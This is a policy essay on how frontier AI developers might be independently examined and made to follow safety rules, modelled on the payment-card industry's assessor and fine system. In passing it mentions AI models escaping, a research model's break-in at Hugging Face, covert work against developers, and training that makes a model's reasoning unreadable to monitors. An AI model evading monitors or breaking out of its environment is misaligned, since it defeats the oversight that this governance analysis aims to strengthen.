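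Two reports from 5 November show how much readers of such assessments get to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader power than the preset categories suggest. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this removal and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to take METR's reasoning on trust.

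METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An evaluator that was only trying to please Anthropic probably would not have published that disagreement.

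Anthropic decides what happens next. In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged the company's argument about risks from automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, to be inadequately supported. METR then expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and promised a further review if the revision materially changed METR's opinion. Anthropic responded to publicity and persuasion in that case, but it might not if the finding meant scrapping a model that had been very expensive to train.

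### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, by contrast, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. Such work can make a model safer, but it isn't an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5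 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts, safety case documents and selected internal alignment tests. They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

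Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The second limit is more troubling. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. If the same thing happened during the pilot, Transluce couldn't tell the public anything about the model responsible. It would still give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI couldn't keep them from its own overseers.

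Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

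Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody has read a certain monitor's alerts since August. A card assessor could include that interview in the report. Apollo could report the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had its own proof, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction guards against one person's gossip or misunderstanding. But assessors often learn from interviews that practice differs from the written procedure, so the restriction gives the company a good deal of control over the most awkward kind of evidence.

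OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for doing something nobody had forced it to do but says it hasn't kept Altman's promise, and he seems right on both points.

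The negotiations over these terms were tense. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial freedom in September, but then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable fear because METR now works at both. But a company's most valuable secrets, such as a new training method that makes a model much more capable, are often also the facts that determine how dangerous a model is.

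### Job offers, donors and future access

Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

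He illustrates this with a rag doll who founded an AI company with his sister. The doll leaves the company, gives his sister his shares and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father, who invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity.

The example is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic. AI companies and evaluators compete for the same few people, and an evaluator spends months demonstrating their skills to the company's managers. OpenAI's protocol at least has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Card assessors can face the same temptation, though few retailers can offer them four times their salary.

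Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure evaluators face to protect their future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Disclosure rules hardly help, because everyone already knows about this conflict. It would go away only if developers could no longer choose their evaluators.

### Who else could do it

Government institutes are one alternative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on developers' goodwill to pay their staff, but they have relied largely on developers' agreement for access. Government institutes can also make mistakes, as AISI did when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection.

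Internal auditors see the most and can start immediately, so they are well suited to finding faults early. At a bank or an airline, they report to the board rather than to the managers they audit, which gives them some protection. But they are still employees, and the public seldom sees their findings, so they are poorly suited to convincing outsiders.

Under a licensing scheme, the government would set the aims, license private verifiers and require each developer to hire one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have advocated such "regulatory markets", arguing that private firms adapt faster than agencies. The scheme resembles the card industry's, with the government in the Council's place. It would also have the same problem, that a developer could look for the most lenient verifier.

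Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026. Joint funding has an advantage over individual fees because no single developer can punish a strict examiner by hiring a different one. But the developers could still exert pressure together, and the handful of large contributors could fairly easily agree that the tests had become too expensive.

The table compares these candidates. The last two rows describe the usual design of such schemes, and a legislature could change any entry in those rows.

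| Examiner | Who appoints | Who pays | What the examiner sees | Who can redact | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment | About what internal risk teams see | Anthropic | METR publishes it, and Anthropic decides what to change |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents | OpenAI | A board committee gets the full report and the public gets part of it |
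| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to show, unless a law requires more | The government, within its agreements with developers | Officials can press for changes or refer the matter to a department with legal powers |
| Internal audit | The developer's board or managers | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer | The board or managers decide |
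| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | What the licensing rules require | The licensing rules decide | The verifier refuses approval, and the developer may try another |
| Industry-funded body | The body | All developers jointly | What its rules or a law require | The body | The body disciplines its member |

The two existing arrangements give examiners the deepest access of any outside examination so far, but in both the developer chooses the examiner and controls redactions. Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

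### Choosing between public and private examiners

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems to work out when governments examine companies themselves and when they leave it to private firms. The cases include airworthiness certificates, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

Governments were most involved in "critical" audits, where the possible harm was large, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive, and the auditor had to see sensitive information. Public officials judge the evidence on nuclear plants themselves, for example, because there are few plants and an accident could be catastrophic. Governments were less involved where there was a lot of routine auditing to do. Thousands of different radio devices reach the market, each can do only modest harm, and private laboratories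 can test them.

Their method for choosing an auditor has three steps.

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor must be a public body or somebody a public body appoints. A company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
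3. Pick the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

A private firm under public oversight can check a developer's training records, for example, because the documents are routine, the check is much the same at every company, and a leak would do little harm. A public body, using experts with security clearances, should test whether a model with its safeguards switched off can help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous, the method is unsettled, and the results would be useful to a terrorist.

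Applied to the duties in a card-style rule for AI, the method gives roughly this division:

| Duty | Why it is more or less critical | Suitable examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff and keeping written procedures | Routine documents, little harm from a leak | Private firm under public oversight |
| Controlling access to networks and weights | Mature methods, but some details would help a thief | Private firm, with cleared staff for the sensitive parts |
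| Reviewing reward code and training environments | Unsettled methods and valuable secrets | Specialists whom a public body appoints |
| Testing for catastrophic abilities | Very large harm, dangerous results | Public body with cleared experts |

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI do the kind of work in the third and fourth rows. They study misbehaviour during training, unreleased models and failures of monitoring systems, which are among the least standardised subjects in the field. It follows from the first step that letting a company choose its own examiner is least appropriate for these audits.

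That is a serious mark against the present arrangements, though the method has limits. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in each industry but did not measure how well the audits work. They assume that a system works when the type of auditor suits the conditions, and nine cases are too few to test this. They also treat the independence of public bodies as an ideal that a real agency may not reach. A government might treat a national champion leniently, or cite safety when it blocks a model for political reasons.

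Having a public body appoint private specialists looks like the best compromise for most of the critical work. METR could do what it does now, with the same six people in the same office, if a public body sent them there and only that body could withdraw them.

### Who would do the examining?

The Council trains people by the thousand. Anthropic has six METR staff, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI.

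A shortage of money explains part of the difference. METR has to compete on pay for people who might otherwise work at AI companies. Its head, posting as elizabethbarnes, says that recruitment is the main limit on its research and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes fundraising a limit on recruitment. Governments are even less able to compete. Stein and colleagues use a salary of $122,000 for a specialist in nuclear cybersecurity, which is unlikely to attract anyone from a frontier developer.

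The other part is harder to fix with money. The Council can train so many assessors because PCI DSS specifies what they should examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing the risk of losing control over AI puts "the cart before the horse". Developers don't make structured claims about that risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring it. A course could teach examiners the routine duties now, but the rest of the work requires capable researchers.

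A rule that relied on government examiners would need many of them. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. At that rate, an agency examining six developers for five threats at the same time could need up to 360. Their own rough estimate for a country like the United States is hundreds of staff. They scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year in 2024. The industry has grown greatly since, though they caution that its size may not track the demand for audits. They expect a high share of the staff to be technical, and note that specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

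Precautions against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but every developer would need its own team, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside. For safety, an examiner who has seen several developers is more useful than one who has seen only one, because they can recognise when a developer is unusually careless.

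A small number of experts can be stretched in several ways. Private firms could take over the routine checks, as the three-step method suggests. A public body could keep a pool of approved academics and specialists to call on for a few weeks at a time, which Stein and colleagues also propose. Developers could lend staff to examine other companies, as hospitals and universities do, though two rivals might secretly agree to go easy on each other. AI can read the records. None of these measures will supply experienced examiners by next spring, so a new rule should probably start with a few critical duties at each developer and expand as people gain experience.

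### Terms for an AI examiner

A rule about examiners might read as follows.

A public body must qualify examiners and assign them to developers. A developer may object to an examiner because of a conflict of interest or a security risk, but may not choose the replacement.

All developers under the rule must pay into a common fund in advance. The public body must pay examiners from this fund, at rates that do not depend on what they find.

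Examiners must disclose their financial interests, recent employment and close personal ties, and their organisations must disclose major donors' stakes in AI companies. Nobody may sign a finding about a developer that employed them in the previous two years. An examiner may not discuss a job with the developer during an examination or for one year afterwards.

The developer must provide whatever access the examination requires. It may request redactions from the public version of a report, and the public body must decide on each request. The public body and the developer's board must receive the full report at the same time.

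*Objective:* An examiner who finds a dangerous fault loses nothing by reporting it.

*Testing procedure, for the body that oversees the examiners:*

1. Choose some examinations at random and have a second team repeat part of the work. Investigate any important fault that only one team found.
2. Give the redacted version of a report to a qualified reader who hasn't seen the full one. If that reader reaches a more favourable conclusion than the examiners did, change the redactions or add a warning.
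3. Find out where former examiners work now, and re-examine their findings about companies that later hired them.

If the two-year limit kept former employees out of assessments entirely, it would immediately exclude many of the people who understand frontier training, because they learned it at a frontier developer, often last year. The clause therefore bars them from signing a finding but lets them advise the team. For example, a former employee may know that the real approvals happen in a chat channel and not in the official system. That person can tell the team, and someone else can check the channel and sign the finding.

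Redactions will cause disputes even if a public body decides them. Suppose the examiners conclude that a new training method makes a model's reasoning unreadable to monitors. The method is the company's most valuable secret and the whole reason for the finding. The public body could publish the conclusion without the method and have a second cleared team confirm it from the full evidence. Outside researchers still couldn't check the argument, and other developers might discover the same method without learning why it is dangerous. In that case the public body should warn them privately, which may mean revealing part of the secret.

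## What makes the rules binding

An assessor's finding changes a company's behaviour only if ignoring it has consequences. In the card system, a company that ignores its assessor can lose money and, in the worst case, the ability to accept cards.

### How a fine reaches a merchant

The card brand fines the acquirer, which recovers the money under a clause in the merchant's contract, often by taking it from the merchant's account. If the merchant still doesn't comply, the acquirer can stop handling its card payments. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and breaching PCI DSS is one of the recorded reasons. Other acquirers check the list before they accept a new customer, so a dropped merchant may struggle to find another acquirer.

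Sellers of compliance services often quote fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, usually without a source, so lawsuits are better evidence. After a data theft at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two acquirers. Genesco had to cover that amount, and it sued Visa in 2013. The fine for breaking the security rules was only $5,000 per acquirer. Nearly all the rest reimbursed the banks that had issued the stolen cards for their losses.

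### Cisero's against the card brands

The best-known dispute over such penalties involved Cisero's, an Italian restaurant in Park City, Utah. In March 2008 Visa told U.S. Bank that the restaurant had mishandled card data and exposed more than 8,000 accounts, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach*. Visa and Mastercard had identified Cisero's as the one place where all the misused cards had been used. They fined the bank, saying the restaurant's till system stored card data unencrypted.

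KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported that Visa first imposed a $5,000 fine and that the two brands then imposed $60,000 more. The bank's processing company, Elavon, took about $10,000 from the restaurant's account and sued in May 2010 for $90,000 in fines and fees.

The owners, Stephen and Cissy McComb, countersued. According to Schneier on Security's *PCI Lawsuit*, they alleged that merchants must sign one-sided contracts whose terms change without notice, and that the industry imposes fines without proving a breach or any fraud losses, then seizes the money before the merchant has a real chance to object. They also accused the brands of profiting from the fines, and in effect complained that the same brands had written the rules and decided that Cisero's broke them.

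The dispute conflated whether thieves had taken card data from Cisero's with whether the restaurant had stored data it should have protected. KSL reports that specialists approved by the processor looked twice for evidence of theft and found none. But such storage breaks PCI DSS even if nobody steals anything, so Cisero's might have deserved a modest fine for the storage without owing anything for fraud. An independent tribunal could have decided the two questions separately. The contract, however, allowed a fine once the system was determined to be non-compliant, and The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, notes that Visa and Mastercard made that determination. In September 2012 a judge let Cisero's restate its claims about the bank's duties to it, which left the fairness of the fines undecided.

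In the card brands' defence, they can't hold a hearing on every suspicious pattern of fraud among millions of merchants, and a pattern that traces back to a single merchant is real evidence. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of companies and could easily hold a hearing for each.

### Compliance as a defence in court

Two American states have written the card standard into their laws and reward companies that follow it.

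Nevada requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. A business that complies isn't liable for damages after a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Because the law refers to the current version, the Council can change what Nevada businesses must do without a vote in the legislature.

Washington State doesn't require companies to comply with PCI DSS. Its law makes a card processor, or a business that handles more than six million card transactions a year, reimburse banks for replacing cards if its lack of reasonable care caused a breach. The company is exempt if the card data was encrypted, or if an annual assessment within the previous year found it compliant with PCI DSS. For this purpose, nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards. If a retailer passes in March and loses a million card numbers in October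 because of a fault the assessor missed, the banks can't recover the cost of new cards under this law, even if the fault looks obvious in hindsight.

The legal scholars Edward Morse and Vasant Raval argue that laws like Washington's move the costs of fraud onto merchants. Under that law, a large merchant that lacks a valid assessment may have to pay when a bank replaces its customers' cards. Otherwise, the bank would often have had to bear the cost or rely on the card network's rules to recover it. Making the merchant pay seems fair if it was careless. But the banks and card brands designed a system in which a copied number was often enough to spend someone else's money, and they have less reason to improve that system if merchants pay for its failures.

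A safe harbour, the legal term for this sort of protection, also denies compensation to whoever would otherwise have received it. In the Washington example, the banks bear that loss, but they belong to the card network and can press for stricter assessments. If a legislature gave certified AI developers the same protection, the loss could fall on a third party with no such influence.

### Why merchants obey

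The card brands have the power to enforce the rules because merchants need to accept cards, and the brands use that power because fraud costs their own networks money. A scheme for frontier AI would need some replacement for both the power and the motive.

No frontier developer has to join a network run by its peers. It can leave a trade association and still train models, sell them and hire staff. It does depend on chip makers, data centres, electricity suppliers and customers, but none of them currently requires a safety assessment like the card industry's as a condition of doing business.

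The small number of frontier AI developers makes them easier to monitor but harder to punish. Visa loses little if one restaurant stops taking cards, but shutting down one of five developers would remove a large part of the industry. It would also harm any hospitals and banks that had built their systems on that developer's model. A threat to withdraw a widely used model is therefore not very credible. A threat to refuse permission before release is more credible, because nobody depends on the model yet.

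Developers do share some losses. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic damaged trust in the whole industry and helped prompt bills that would bind every frontier developer. Each company therefore has some interest in its rivals' conduct, but a weaker one than a bank has when it must refund a customer. That interest also does little to protect outsiders, who could bear much of the harm.

### Weak members or catastrophe

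Mitch and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for setting up a security regime. One is to protect an interdependent system from its weakest members, as with payment cards. The other is to prevent a catastrophe, as with nuclear plants.

A regime of the first kind can succeed while tolerating failures. The card network survives if thieves rob a few hundred merchants a year, and it can improve matters by bringing most of the others up to standard. A catastrophe regime can't work with averages in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

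1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If four of them join a voluntary scheme that cuts their risk to 0.2% and the fifth stays out, the chance falls to

1 − (0.998^4 × 0.98) ≈ 2.8%.

That is a big improvement, but the company outside the scheme now accounts for roughly 70% of the remaining danger. A voluntary scheme is also most likely to lose the developer that takes safety least seriously.

Frontier AI fits both descriptions to some extent. If a thief steals the weights from the least careful developer, its rivals lose part of their lead and the public faces a model without safeguards. Mitch and colleagues say the choice of regime should depend mainly on its rationale, on how dangerous decision-makers think AI is, and on whether market incentives are enough. They think government-led rules may be justified if decision-makers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, while a lighter regime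 may be justified if they see less risk.

They set out four options and rate each one:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it spares industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

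Under the first option, Congress would pass a law and set up an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would submit security plans, undergo inspections and government attempts to break in, and face penalties that increase with the severity of the offence, up to suspension of their operations. The second option would extend the scheme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and a developer that failed would lose its authorisation. Under the fourth option, companies would choose their own practices, and the government would share intelligence and help with tests and staff vetting.

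Industry-led certification looks most like the card system. Developers would join voluntarily, undergo an outside audit and appear in a public register, and a consortium could suspend those that broke the rules. Yet it gets nearly the worst rating for compliance. A developer without a certificate would lose some reputation, whereas a merchant dropped by its acquirer can't take cards. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern security more than models that do harm on their own. The low compliance rating still seems right, because copying the card industry's committees and certificates would not reproduce its control over payments.

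### Substitutes for a card network

#### Government contracts

An agency can refuse to buy from a developer that neglects the required practices, much as an acquirer can refuse a merchant. The government needs no new law for this, but the developer can decline the contract if it finds the terms too strict. Mitch and colleagues see that freedom as a reason the terms might stay mild. A purchase condition might also cover only the model the agency buys. Such a contract would have missed the research model behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in unless it covered all of the company's development.

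#### Cloud providers

A cloud company could take the acquirer's role by making a safety assessment a condition of renting its chips. It controls something a developer needs and could cut off a training run within minutes. However, a provider would often be judging its own laboratory, its own investment or a direct rival, because Google is both a large cloud provider and a frontier developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that are also their customers. Some developers also run their own data centres. If several providers agreed to refuse a customer, they could be sued under competition law. Cloud companies are better placed to report how much computing power a customer uses than to decide whether the customer is safe.

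#### Insurers

An insurer that would pay for a developer's accidents has a good reason to inspect the developer, as a fire insurer inspects a factory before covering it. It can charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage. But insurers set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to use. An insurer may also exclude the worst outcomes from the policy, which removes its reason to inspect for them. And a developer can go uninsured unless a law or a customer requires coverage.

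American nuclear law offers a way to create the shared loss that frontier AI lacks. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large reactor must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute up to a fixed amount. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of plants it doesn't own. AI developers could fund a similar pool to compensate outsiders harmed by any of their models. The Act also caps what the industry owes. A cap for AI developers would have to be high, because a low one would weaken their financial interest in each other's safety.

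#### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a reward instead of a penalty. The government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would be optional, but a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm done to others) when a customer misuses its model. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against lowering standards to attract developers.

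Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and thinks competing bodies would try different approaches. Certification would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because models change almost weekly and the idea of a single finished model may become outdated. Certifying the whole company would suit a rule about engineering practices well.

The number of developers that join would depend on how much they expect to lose in court. Suppose certification and the practices it requires cost $30 million a year. A developer that sees a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment for customer misuse would avoid an expected loss of $10 million a year by joining, so it stays out. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50 million, so it joins. Courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to know which figure is closer. If developers won a series of these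 cases, the protection would become nearly worthless.

Liability also gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. A 0.1% chance of $2 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion to society. If the developer has only $500 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $500 million, so it will spend too little on prevention even if courts work perfectly. Protection from lawsuits reduces the developer's expected loss further, and society gets in return only the precautions that the certifier manages to enforce.

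The protection covers only customer misuse, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, which no customer caused. But it would apply to one of the cases people fear most, in which a customer uses a model to build a weapon for a terrorist attack. The attacker is unlikely to have the money to compensate the victims, who would have lost their claim against the developer. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would give the other duties in a proposed industry framework consequences. It adds that someone still has to turn that principle into a workable legal standard.

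#### Statute

A law can cover every developer in a country, including any that would stay out of a voluntary scheme. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, because companies can abandon voluntary commitments.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the duty. If a developer gains *G* by skipping a practice, and the regulator detects this with probability *q*, a fine *F* removes the expected gain only if *F* is at least *G*/*q*. Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by releasing a model two weeks early without repeating its tests, and has an even chance of being caught. The fine would have to be at least $100 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer subject to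 the heaviest duties in its law. Fines under the EU's AI Act scale better with a developer's size, since they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

The power to delay a release is probably stronger than either. It removes the head start that made skipping the tests attractive, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate what the head start was worth.

### Three proposals in Congress

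As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress have made three substantial proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What could stop a model | Status |
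|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model | July version in committee; revised by Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refusal of the approval that a model would need before release | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an emergency order | Discussion draft of 2 December |

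The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Trahan, a Democrat, and other members of both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan's revision would no longer take precedence over stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision also contains no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors would have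 no common list of practices to check.

The MONITOR Act would go further by creating a licence for each advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued in September that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies. Hashim and colleagues say that the licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement, because a developer refused under a written law can at least ask which condition it failed. Licensing would also give the regulator the kind of control over access that the card brands have.

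A rule modelled on Requirement 6 would fit most easily into the SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The regulator could write training, review and testing into the safety standards that every model must meet, and its own staff would test models before internal or external deployment. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the legislation would include civil penalties, emergency authority over dangerous models and due process for the companies. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is the part of the risk that Ball's protection does not cover.

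The draft also covers AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could require a company to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The card standard has no comparable requirements. It governs how carefully a company writes software, not how much the software improves.

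Timing is the draft's main weakness. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other duties would start only after 18 months. Unpassed bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the draft in the next Congress.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How binding that deadline is will depend on what the government does to a developer that misses it.

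### Terms for enforcement

A card-style rule for AI could replace the brands' control over payments with a permit, and their shared fraud losses with a common fund.

A developer above the threshold must hold a permit for each large training run, for internal use of the resulting model and for its release. The regulator may attach conditions to a permit, and must suspend it while a failure that could lead to catastrophic harm remains uncorrected.

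Fines must exceed the developer's estimated gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of detection. The money must not go to the regulator, the examiners or other developers. The regulator must show its evidence to the developer, and a separate tribunal must hear the developer's answer before any fine takes effect. An emergency stop takes effect at once but lapses after 14 days unless the tribunal confirms it.

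All developers must contribute to a fund that compensates outsiders harmed by any of their models.

*Objective:* No developer gains by neglecting a required practice.

*Testing procedure, for the body that oversees the regulator:*

1. For a sample of violations, estimate what the developer gained and compare it with the fine and the cost of any delay.
2. Read the emergency orders that the tribunal refused to confirm, and find out why the regulator issued them.
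3. Compare the treatment of developers that hold government contracts with the treatment of those that don't.

Under these terms, Cisero's would have kept its $10,000 until an independent reviewer had examined its till. The hearing is less useful to a developer whose product launches in three days, because even a successful appeal may come too late. The tribunal therefore needs members who understand the subject and can hear cases at short notice.

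Violations are harder to deal with when they are discovered only after release. Suppose the regulator finds that a developer never repeated its tests on a model that a million businesses now use. Suspending the permit immediately could cause more harm than the missing tests, so the regulator might order the tests within a week, restrict the riskiest functions meanwhile and stop the model only if it fails. The developer would know this in advance and might count on it. A fine that removes the gain from skipping the tests is most useful here, since the regulator can't credibly threaten an immediate shutdown.

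### Cost, small firms and foreign rivals

Besides the risk to small firms, Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness. Developers have raised similar complaints. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry resisted the auditing and data-sharing provisions of an earlier congressional draft, which also proposed fines of $1 million per violation.

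Audit fees are the weakest part of the complaint about cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit starts at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. Delay and senior engineers' time cost far more. A regulator can reduce the delay by reviewing a model while the developer is still working on it, but only if the regulator has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It thinks that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster than assessment by a new private industry.

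The worry about small firms deserves more weight. A compliance department costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so established developers can afford to comply with rules that would stop a newcomer. Schiff welcomes the biggest AI companies' calls for regulation, but a company might call for it out of sincere concern or because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. Ball adds that a fixed threshold covers more firms as technology advances, because today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary.

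In response, the July FRONTIER Act gives smaller developers lighter duties. That works for paperwork and fees but badly for testing, because a company with 50 employees could train a model with the same dangerous abilities as a model from a company with 5,000. A better rule would exempt models that are clearly behind the frontier, whoever made them, and subsidise the examination of dangerous models from small firms. Revising the threshold regularly would deal with most of Ball's point.

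Foreign competition is a harder problem. A payment-card rule applies wherever merchants take the cards, so a shop can't escape it by moving abroad. A national AI law can bind a foreign company that wants to sell in the country, but it can't do much about a developer elsewhere that publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards. If strict rules slowed domestic developers by six months and foreign ones caught up, the most dangerous models might come from companies that domestic examiners can't visit.

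Some of the required practices, such as protecting a new model's weights from theft, would help a country keep its lead, because a rival that steals the weights avoids the cost of developing the model. Others take little time, such as checking that a test environment has no internet connection. The objection that rules would shrink a country's lead is strongest against long waits for approval and limits on the growth of capabilities, which deliberately slow developers down. Those rules would be much easier to defend if other countries with frontier developers adopted them too.

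## Whether card-industry audits improved security

Permits and fines can make developers follow a rule, but that helps only if following the rule prevents harm. The card industry's record, which covers more than two decades, bears on three questions: whether companies comply, whether a certificate shows that they comply, and whether companies that comply suffer fewer thefts. If the standard required the wrong things, every merchant could hold an accurate certificate and thieves could still steal as many card numbers as before.

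### How long compliance lasts

The best figures on compliance come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), which pools data from six assessor firms, including Verizon. It uses interim assessments, which assessors carry out before a company's annual assessment is due. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim assessments show whether they had kept their controls in place.

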